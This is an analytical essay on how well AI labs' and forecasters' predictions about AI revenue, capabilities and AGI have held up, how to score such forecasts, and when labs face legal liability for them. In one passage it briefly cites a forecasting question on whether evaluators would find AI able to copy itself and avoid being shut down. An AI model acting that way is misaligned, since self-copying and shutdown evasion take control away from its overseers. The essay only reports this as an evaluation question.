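Almost everyone has underestimated how much money AI companies would make. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was about $6.4 billion. Epoch calculated that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even if they had tripled the correct starting figure, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

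The same thing happened the next year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which expected rapid AI progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may have been too high this time.

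Amodei told Patel in February that he could not plan on Anthropic's revenue continuing to grow tenfold a year. At that rate, revenue of $10 billion at the start of 2026 would reach about $56 billion by the end of September. Anthropic was ahead of that path, which Amodei had considered too risky to bet on. He had not forecast this growth, so it doesn't count as an accurate prediction, but people who took his talk of trillions as a sales pitch now have reason to be a little less sure of that.

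The rest of the economy has changed much less. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch joked that this looked like a technologist's usual mistake of overrating the technology's importance.

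Nardo (2026) argued in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that technical forecasts generally hold up better than political and cultural ones. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, the technical predictions held up and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Forecasters did well on the technology by extending trends that sounded like science fiction, but elections and new laws have no such trends to extend. If Nardo is right, a lab's good record of predicting what its models can do is little evidence that it can predict what they will do to society.

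### One hit in five

The harshest verdict comes from AI Forecast Ledger, a website that logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". As of August 15, 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 12 predictions, had settled five, and counted one of those as correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's model scored 35 out of 42 that year, the minimum for gold.

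Three of the four misses were by lab leaders: Amodei on code, Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. On September 4 the AI Forecast Ledger still showed one hit in five, but it listed only 11 predictions because one about agents earning revenue was no longer on the page.

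Five predictions are too few to show much about the labs' accuracy. Even if they were a random sample, one correct prediction in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. They are also not a random sample, because bold predictions usually get more attention than modest ones, such as a forecast of 40% on FrontierMath.

Suppose that an event will happen in 2030, and that 90 people forecast dates spread evenly from 2026 to 2034, ten for each year. Their average forecast is right. A site that logs the ten most startling forecasts will pick the ten for 2026, all of which will miss. Even if the site logged all 90, only the 20 earliest would have come due by the end of 2027, and those would all be misses too. A recently started record of dated predictions will therefore tend to make optimists look bad, even if they are no worse at forecasting than anyone else.

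The same effect probably explains some of jessicata's results. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 in her latest collection, she graded one correct, one partly correct and nine false or mostly false. Eight of those nine overestimated AI. She noted that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. AI Digest and LEAP avoid this problem by asking everyone they invite the same question, including people who would never have volunteered a forecast, but their results depend on whom they invite.

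Counting hits and misses also hides how wrong a forecast was, and in which direction. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, a prediction that jessicata marked false. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about nine months after the deadline. If the solution is right, someone who had said "by 2054" would score a hit despite being out by 28 years. OpenAI's forecast of "very small discoveries" would also be a hit, because a system that can make large discoveries can presumably make small ones. A forecast that is slightly too early therefore scores worse than one that is far too late, which is a large part of why the Ledger and Todd disagree.

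The verdict on a forecast can also depend on the choice of measure. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger would have graded him right if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It graded him wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That increase shows that his advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but it doesn't settle whether the software could read a scan better than a person, since hospitals might keep their radiologists for other reasons.

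Even people grading their own forecasts get different results depending on the method. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count as half. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grouped related predictions before combining them, and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Treating each prediction separately gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this method less reliable. In July they raised their main estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

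The Ledger helpfully publishes its rules and evidence, so readers can dispute individual verdicts. It also has two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check verdicts without seeing each other's answers. Using Grok creates a possible conflict of interest, because Elon Musk's company makes it and the site grades Musk, although his prediction was marked as a miss.

In these records, lab leaders have predicted what AI can do in mathematics more accurately than the expert panels, and OpenAI's leaders were even too cautious. Their forecasts about AI at work have been too early, and what Amodei and Altman each predicted did not happen by the dates they gave. Musk's forecasts that AI would be generally superior to people have been wrong so far. These conclusions rest on a handful of statements, because labs seldom answer the surveys' questions in a form that can be scored alongside the other groups'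 answers.

### What nobody has scored

The most important claims can't be judged yet. None of the leaders' dates for AGI or superintelligence has passed except Musk's, and Amodei's warning about unemployment runs to 2030. The Ledger lists Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years as pending. It doesn't cover launch dates, so it doesn't count Grok 5's delays as misses.

Some forecasts can never be scored because they rely on a lab's own rating scale and the lab later drops it, usually for a respectable reason. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median respondent gave a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework, which left no rating to check the forecast against.

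LEAP's written rule counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that a system on sale can outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. This implies an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

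Amodei had told Patel in February that he was about 90% sure of a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years. A system could meet his definition and not LEAP's, or the reverse, but that difference doesn't explain such a large gap. The experts who gave 20% belong to a panel that has repeatedly underestimated AI. This is a reason to move toward Amodei's estimate, but not all the way, because the panel's known errors are on benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, while LEAP's definition requires AI to do nearly every office job well. The rule also has a weakness, because the people who decide whether AGI has arrived also forecast when it would.

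Panelists have raised their forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040, though nobody can check those forecasts until then. They rated its importance in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

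Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades with LEAP experts' estimate of a 2% chance of any AI-related catastrophe by 2050. If both had meant extinction by 2050, humanity's survival until then would be only about 1.3 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under Amodei's (98% versus 75%).

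## Building a track record and deciding how much to believe

Humanity's survival to 2050 would hardly settle an argument about the risk of extinction, but labs also make many smaller claims that anyone could easily score. Scoring those for a few years would give a better basis for judging a lab's next claim than today's scorecards, which cover either a handful of famous predictions or the forecasts of people outside the labs.

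### Keeping the record

On the day a lab makes a claim, the record keeper copies the exact words, notes the speaker and the deadline, and writes a resolution criterion. If the lab gave no probability, the record keeper also writes down the probability the words seem to imply. Someone who recorded "will emerge" as 80% in March 2025 could not quietly change it to 50% in July 2027. The record should include dull claims as well as startling ones, because a list of only startling claims will make almost any forecaster look reckless.

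*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a "clairvoyance test" for criteria. A question needs more work if someone who can see the future would have to ask what it meant before answering. "Will OpenAI have an automated AI researcher by March 2028?" fails the test because the clairvoyant would need to know how much human supervision the system may have.

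Some claims are too vague to fix this way. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser suggested leaving the claim vague, naming a judge, and forecasting the judge's verdict. His example was a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide what counted as convincing, and if they disagreed, three named physicists would vote.

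With judges, forecasters are partly predicting the judges' psychology. Using judges can also be expensive, because good ones are busy. But it may be the only practical way to settle a claim such as "AGI by 2030", and OpenAI and Microsoft chose something similar when they agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The judges should have no stake in the verdict, which rules out the lab and probably its loudest critics.

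Even a precise criterion can fail if nobody can find the figures. In a study Muehlhauser commissioned, researchers tried to check a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. They found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. A lab's internal figures will be even harder to check than census figures. The record keeper should name the source that will settle each question, and a second one in case the lab stops publishing the first.

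Misses stay in the record, and so do forecasts that the lab has withdrawn or revised. If a lab moves a date from 2026 to 2027, the record keeper logs a second forecast and still scores the first when its deadline arrives. Otherwise a lab could avoid misses by revising each forecast just before its deadline.

### Scoring the record

The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened. For one forecast it is

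(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% will score exactly 0.25.

Suppose a lab announces ten release dates, says each time that it is 90% sure of meeting the date, and meets six. Each hit adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is

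(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

The lab would have scored better by saying 50% every time. If it had said 60% every time, each hit would have added 0.16 and each miss 0.36, for an average score of 0.24.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by shading their probabilities. If an event's true chance is *p*, the expected score is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*. In the example, the first term is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, which is the whole difference between 0.33 and 0.24.

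A lab that says 60% every time and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a customer still can't tell which of the ten models will be late. Suppose another forecaster gives 80% to five of the dates and 40% to the other five, and the lab meets four of the first group and two of the second. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.20, because the forecasts separate the likelier dates from the less likely ones.

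A good score may also mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser pointed out that anyone can look accurate by forecasting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. The record keeper can allow for this by scoring simple rules on the same questions, such as "every model will be as late as the previous one" or "benchmark scores will keep rising at last year's rate". A lab with inside information about its own models ought to beat these rules easily.

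The Brier score does little to separate good forecasts from bad ones when the event is rare and terrible. If one forecaster gave a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gave it 1%, and it happened, they would score 0.81 and 0.98, which are both bad and not very different. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events, which is −ln(*f*) when the event happens. The two forecasters would then score 2.3 and 4.6, and someone who had called the catastrophe impossible would get an infinitely bad score.

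### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 50% chance. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of hits and misses, 56 contain two hits or fewer. So about 5% of the time this forecaster will be right at most twice in ten, and most observers will conclude that the forecaster doesn't understand the subject. If twenty such forecasters each made ten forecasts, there would be a two in three chance that at least one would look this bad.

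Ten forecasts are also too few to identify many overconfident forecasters. Someone who says 50% about events that happen only 30% of the time will get two or fewer hits in ten about 38% of the time. That result is useful evidence, since it is seven times as likely from this forecaster as from a calibrated one, but the overconfident forecaster will usually get three or more hits and go unnoticed.

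Fifty forecasts are much more informative. The calibrated forecaster would get 19 or fewer hits about 6% of the time, and the overconfident one about 92% of the time. A busy lab could make fifty checkable claims about prices, dates and benchmark scores within a couple of years, but it can't build a similar record on the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

These figures assume the events are independent, but the outcomes a lab predicts are often linked. If ten forecasts all depend on whether the next training run goes well, they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, a calibrated forecaster who said 50% ten times would get either ten hits or none. The record keeper can reduce this problem by counting several claims about one model as little more than a single claim, and by spreading the record over several years.

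### Does skill at short range carry over?

No lab will have enough scored forecasts of transformative AI in time for them to be useful, so people would like to judge a lab's long-range claims by its record on nearer ones. The 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* listed as an open question whether people who are well calibrated over shorter periods are also well calibrated over longer ones. It counted anything beyond five years as long-term. By that standard, many of the labs' recent claims about transformative AI are only medium-term, which makes the question a little easier.

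Muehlhauser tried to use old forecasts to learn whether long-range forecasting works, and mostly failed. He observed that people who think it works tend to list a few forecasts that look prescient, while people who think it doesn't list a few that look ridiculous. Systematic studies avoid this selective use of examples, but they need forecasts that someone can score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Something like the internet was growing throughout that period, so whether the forecast was right depends on whether "wide" meant thousands of people or billions.

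Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities. Often nobody had planned to check their forecasts, so they had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check, and he concluded that little of value could easily be learned from them. Half a century of published predictions therefore left very little evidence about whether to believe the next one, though the forecasts weren't necessarily bad. Most of what labs say about AGI would leave just as little evidence.

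Tetlock and colleagues had better data. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a total of 47 people, including 15 experts on nuclear weapons, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely certain borders were to change. The last forecast period ended in 2022. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of a formula that gave every country the same probability, based on how often such events actually happened over the forecast period.

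| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: formula | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: formula | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The errors grew with time, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. Compared with the formula, the nuclear experts did better at 25 years than at five. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to countries that did not. Expertise on borders did not improve the forecasts.

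Accuracy depended at least as much on the subject as on how far ahead the forecasters looked. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, scored forecasters on roughly the chance that they gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The nuclear experts scored 0.97 at 25 years, while forecasters of border changes scored 0.86 at five. Tetlock and colleagues thought this might be because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas the causes of secession are much less clear. If AI is similar, labs might be able to predict what their models can do further ahead than they can predict what happens to jobs.

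There is also some evidence that early skill lasts, since accuracy fell more slowly on the topic where experts had an advantage from the start. But this comparison covers only two topics, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change. They described their results as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history", a description few people would apply to AI since 2022.

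Other research on forecasting about a year or two ahead is encouraging. Muehlhauser reported that superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before. Ordinary forecasters were no better than chance a year ahead. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined forecasts about AI that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. They were no less accurate on questions that took about two years to settle than on those that took less than one. However, the forecasts only narrowly beat chance overall, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

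The most direct test so far came from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due with the probabilities they gave for various disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The best and worst forecasters held much the same range of views about the long run, so knowing who was most accurate did not help anyone choose between those views. This may be partly because participants differed little in skill, since the gap between the most and least accurate groups was small enough to be chance. More of the questions come due in 2030.

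A better record on shorter forecasts also may not help anyone choose between century-long ones. Tetlock's nuclear experts had the better record, and they gave nuclear war a lower chance over 10 years than the other forecasters did (5% against 13%). But over a century, the two groups gave almost the same estimates (40% and 42%).

So a lab that has been right about its last fifty release claims has earned a good deal of trust in its next one and a little in its claims about 2030. Similarly, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, says there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast, on AGI.

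### A check that doesn't need the future

People can at least check whether a long-range forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening every year, its chance of happening within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. People commonly underestimate how fast such risks add up. Tetlock's forecasters generally raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened. The nuclear experts, who were also the most accurate, came closest to the increase this calculation gives.

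Amodei's forecasts do well on this test. In February 2026 he gave powerful AI a 50% chance. If he meant within three years, the formula gives an annual chance of about 21% and a ten-year chance of 90%, which matches his own ten-year figure. He may not have had a formula in mind, the chance need not be the same every year, and coherent forecasts can still be wrong. But a forecaster who said 50% within three years and 55% within ten would have to explain why powerful AI, if it hadn't arrived by 2029, would be so unlikely to arrive in the following seven years.

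### Predictions along the way

A lab that wants people to believe a forecast about 2030 could say what it expects to see in 2027 if the forecast is right. Greenblatt had to work out such milestones for Anthropic because the company had published almost none. A useful milestone is likely if the forecast is right and unlikely otherwise.

Suppose you think a lab's forecast for 2030 has a 20% chance of coming true. The lab names a milestone for 2027 that it would reach 90% of the time if the forecast were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. Out of 100 possible futures, the forecast is right in 20, and the lab reaches the milestone in 18 of those and in 24 of the other 80. So if the lab reaches the milestone, the forecast is right in 18 of 42 futures, or 43%. If the lab misses, the chance falls to about 3%.

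Suppose the milestone is only that the lab's 2027 model will beat its 2026 model on some benchmark. The lab would almost certainly manage that whether or not its 2030 forecast was right, so its success would raise your 20% to about 21%. Labs often reach milestones like this, and each one feels like progress toward AGI.

Good milestones are hard to find. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and its risks, and asked what events would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them officially superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own view. A question scored well if it was likely to change their minds a lot, so an event that would be shocking but almost certainly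 won't happen scored poorly.

The questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as comparable popular questions on forecasting websites. One of the popular questions concerned a famous bet about whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. It had only 0.27% of the value of learning the final answer. The best of the new questions due by 2030 was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, and it had 3.55%.

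So the best near-term question was worth less than 4% as much as knowing the answer. These figures are rough, because they come from only eight people making quick guesses about improbable events. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar result from 22 people who worked on the problem for eight weeks. Half were worried about AI and half were skeptical. The typical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 ended up at 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the skeptics. The group looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

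Milestones may work better for claims about when AI will reach some level of ability. Far less has to happen between an AI that completes month-long research projects in 2027 and an automated researcher in 2028 than between a finding in 2030 and a catastrophe in 2090, which would depend partly on decisions by people not yet born. Nobody has yet measured how informative such milestones are, and the labs are best placed to propose them. Outsiders have started to practice on the harder question of catastrophe. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction by 2100 together with four of the near-term indicators from the study by McCaslin and colleagues.

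### From a record to a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a claim should change someone's mind. It needs three numbers: how likely the reader thought the thing was before the lab spoke (*p*), how likely the lab would be to make the claim if it were true (*a*), and how likely the lab would be to make it if it were false (*b*). After hearing the claim, the reader should give it a probability of

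*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for any lab, so the numbers that follow are only illustrations. Suppose a reader gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by some date. A lab then announces that it will. Labs like making such announcements, so suppose this one would do so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The reader's 10% should rise to

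0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54) = 14%.

Now suppose the lab says that its new model is better than the old one at some task, a claim the reader had given a 50% chance of being true. Customers will find out within a week whether it is true, so the lab would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and only 0.1 if it were false. The reader should raise their estimate from 50% to 90%.

The two examples differ in how surprising the claim is as well as in how freely the lab makes it. The table separates these.

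| Kind of claim | Reader began at 10% | Reader began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range (0.9 if true, 0.6 if false) | 14% | 60% |
| Release (0.9 if true, 0.1 if false) | 50% | 90% |

When a usually careful lab makes a claim that seemed 90% likely to be false, the claim has only an even chance of being true. A record of ordinary claims that came true is therefore not enough to make an extraordinary one probable.

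The 0.6 could describe an honest lab. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a sincere lab will also predict it in many futures where it doesn't come. The prediction is equally uninformative whether the lab can't tell if it's true or doesn't care, but the difference matters if the reader has to decide whether to trust the lab about something else.

When a lab talks freely, its silence can be more informative than its announcements. This lab would stay silent 10% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so its silence should lower the reader's estimate from 10% to under 3%. That is a larger proportional change than an announcement would have caused. If an enthusiastic lab stops naming dates, its silence is probably more informative than the dates were, unless its lawyers asked it to stop.

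If three labs made the same long-range claim, the reader's 10% should rise to less than 27%, the figure for three independent claims. The labs' claims wouldn't be independent because, as Sarma and colleagues note, labs and forecasters share social networks and incentives and can therefore make the same mistakes. When one executive makes the same prediction at three conferences, the second and third times should hardly count.

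A track record can supply some of these numbers. For claims of a familiar kind, the simplest method is to use the lab's past success rate, with an allowance for luck. A common rule adds one to the number of correct claims and two to the total number of claims. A lab that was right in eight of ten similar claims would then have a 75% chance of being right about the next, and a lab with a single correct claim would have a 67% chance instead of 100%. Estimating *a* and *b* takes more work, because the record keeper must also note when the lab could have made a claim and didn't.

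### What to do about it

People who agree on a probability may still act differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Most customers need a lab's long-range claims least of all.

Suppose a law firm is deciding whether to switch to a new model. Switching costs $10,000 in staff time, and it will save $50,000 if the lab's claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the claim has a 90% chance of being true, the firm should expect to gain $35,000 by switching at once. A trial that showed whether the claim was true would have a 10% chance of saving the firm the $10,000 switching cost, so it is worth up to $1,000. If the lab had a poor record and the chance were 50%, the same trial would be worth up to $5,000. Customers of a reliable lab can therefore spend less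 on testing, which gives labs a commercial reason to be reliable.

The firm can ignore what the lab says about 2030 unless it is about to sign a contract that runs until then. In that case, signing a shorter contract is usually better than forming an opinion about AGI.

An investor can't ignore the possibility of transformative AI by 2030, but must also compare its probability with the one implied by the share price. Suppose a lab's shares will be worth $500 if transformative AI arrives on the lab's schedule and $50 if it doesn't. An investor who thought this had a 10% chance would value a share at $95. If the lab's claim raised that estimate to 14%, the value would rise to $113. But if the shares are selling for $150, the price already implies a 22% chance, so the investor shouldn't buy, even though the claim raised their estimate.

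Sarma and colleagues rate other people's investment as one of the more robust signals about AI, while warning that markets can be irrational. But if those people invested because they believed the lab, their investment isn't independent evidence, and an investor who counts both the lab's claim and the money is counting the claim twice. The value of a share also depends on whether the lab keeps the profits from transformative AI or loses them to competitors or taxes, which a forecast of AI's abilities doesn't predict.

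An official may have good reason to act on a forecast that will probably turn out wrong. Suppose transformative AI would cause $20 billion of harm in an unprepared country, and preparing would cost $1 billion and prevent all of it. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of transformative AI is above 5%. It prevents an expected $2.8 billion of harm if the chance is 14%, and $2 billion if it is the 10% the official started with. Preparing is worthwhile at both estimates, so the official doesn't need to decide how much to believe the lab.

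About six times in seven, the country will have spent the money on something that didn't happen by that date. Voters may complain, but the official should have expected this, and it doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like the one on September 11, 2001, which governments plan for in detail even if they think it unlikely.

The calculation depends heavily on how well the preparation would work. If it prevented only a quarter of the harm, the break-even chance would be 20%, and the official should keep the money. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts seldom help with this, because an official who learns that something has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know which policies would change that chance.

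Arguments of this kind can also justify too much. A 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in harm would justify spending $10 billion, and someone can always imagine a larger harm. Sarma and colleagues add that the downsides of preparing too early are easy to overlook. Premature rules may discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted.

They suggest starting with measures that would be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems. For dangerous capabilities, officials should assume the shorter plausible timeline and test models before release, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until there are signs of displacement, but legislators need years to set up the programs to deliver it, so they have to start before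 anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

Officials can also decide in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They advise against tying an automatic response to either event. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

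## Legal liability for claims about future capabilities

Customers and investors can sometimes sue a lab if they lose money because they believed its claims. Under US law, they rarely win just because a forecast turned out wrong. They have a much better chance if the lab misstated present facts, including what its executives knew and believed when they made the forecast.

### Fact, opinion, praise or forecast

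When investors sue a company over its statements, a judge first decides what kind of statement each one is. OpenAI's announcement that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's top tier is a statement of fact, because it was already true or false when OpenAI published it. "Generational leap", Brockman's phrase for the same model, is probably what lawyers call puffery, praise so vague that courts assume no reasonable investor would rely on it. An opinion tells listeners what the speaker thinks and usually begins with words such as "we believe". A forward-looking statement describes a company's plans or expectations, such as next year's revenue or a product it hopes to build.

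Many statements combine a forecast with a claim about the present. "We are on track to release the model in October" is partly a forecast and partly a claim to investors about current progress. If the chief executive says this after engineers have told them that October is impossible, the claim about current progress is false. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover the part of such a statement that concerns the present.

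Investors who sue for fraud must prove that a statement was false, that it was important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision, that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. These rules apply to private companies too.

Violations of consumer law are easier to prove in some ways. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. A lab that advertised a score it had never measured could be liable even if it sincerely believed its guess.

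### The 1995 safe harbor

Congress gave forecasts special protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Executives had complained that shareholders sued whenever a forecast failed and the share price fell, and that it was safest not to make forecasts at all.

Under the act's "safe harbor", a listed company can defeat a private suit over a forward-looking statement in two main ways. It can show that it labeled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what might make it wrong. It also wins if the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Proving recklessness isn't enough, although it can be for a statement of fact.

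The two defenses are alternatives, so in the Ninth Circuit, what executives privately believed doesn't matter if the warnings are good enough. A company could in principle escape a private suit over a forecast that nobody there believed. But the warnings must be specific, and the safe harbor doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, from bringing its own case.

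Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, from the safe harbor. Investors know least about a company at that point, and the company has the strongest reason to impress them. Private companies don't get the safe harbor either, because it covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC.

### When is an opinion misleading?

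A company that can't use the safe harbor can still write "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court decided how much protection those words give. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in its documents for a share sale that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued.

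The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Under Justice Elena Kagan's ruling, investors can still argue that the company didn't hold the opinion it stated. They can also argue that the statement included a false fact, as when a television maker says it believes its sets are the sharpest because of a patented technology they don't contain. Or they can argue that the company left out facts about the basis for its opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, someone who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will usually assume the company asked a lawyer.

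This third argument is the most useful against a lab. If a lab wrote that it believed it would build an automated researcher by 2028, investors would probably assume that somebody had studied the question. If the forecast came from a slogan in a marketing meeting and the lab's own researchers had put the chance at 5%, the statement could be misleading. But Kagan added that a company needn't disclose every fact that points the other way, so one skeptical memo would not be enough to make it misleading.

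A lab that gave a probability would also be stating an opinion. "We think there is a 30% chance" is true if the lab thinks so, whatever happens later.

### Before, during and after a listing

A company that goes public must file a registration statement with the SEC. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to buyers. People who bought the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an important false statement or left out a required fact. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error. Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and the officers who signed the statement can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use this defense.

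| | While private | In the registration statement | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable to investors for fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liable to investors for an honest mistake of fact | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| 1995 safe harbor for forecasts | No | No | Yes |

So a lab's forecasts get their strongest protection soon after it has sold its shares.

Liability can run to billions of dollars. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that the offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. At $83 a share, that is about 980 million shares. If the price fell to $60 because of a false statement in the registration statement, and everyone who bought at $83 still held their shares, they could claim up to $23 a share,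 or roughly $22.5 billion. Anthropic would not have to pay for any part of the fall that it could show had another cause.

The SEC doesn't check whether a lab's claims are right. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, went public in June. A much larger group of shareholders can therefore sue Musk for fraud over the next date he gives for Grok 5, but as the head of a listed company he can also use the safe harbor for forward-looking statements.

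### What a company may say on the way to market

The "gun-jumping" rules also bar a company preparing to list from making statements that stir up demand for its shares before investors can read a prospectus. Anthropic's June 1, 2026 announcement that it had confidentially filed a draft was two short paragraphs long. It gave no price or number of shares and made no claims about AI.

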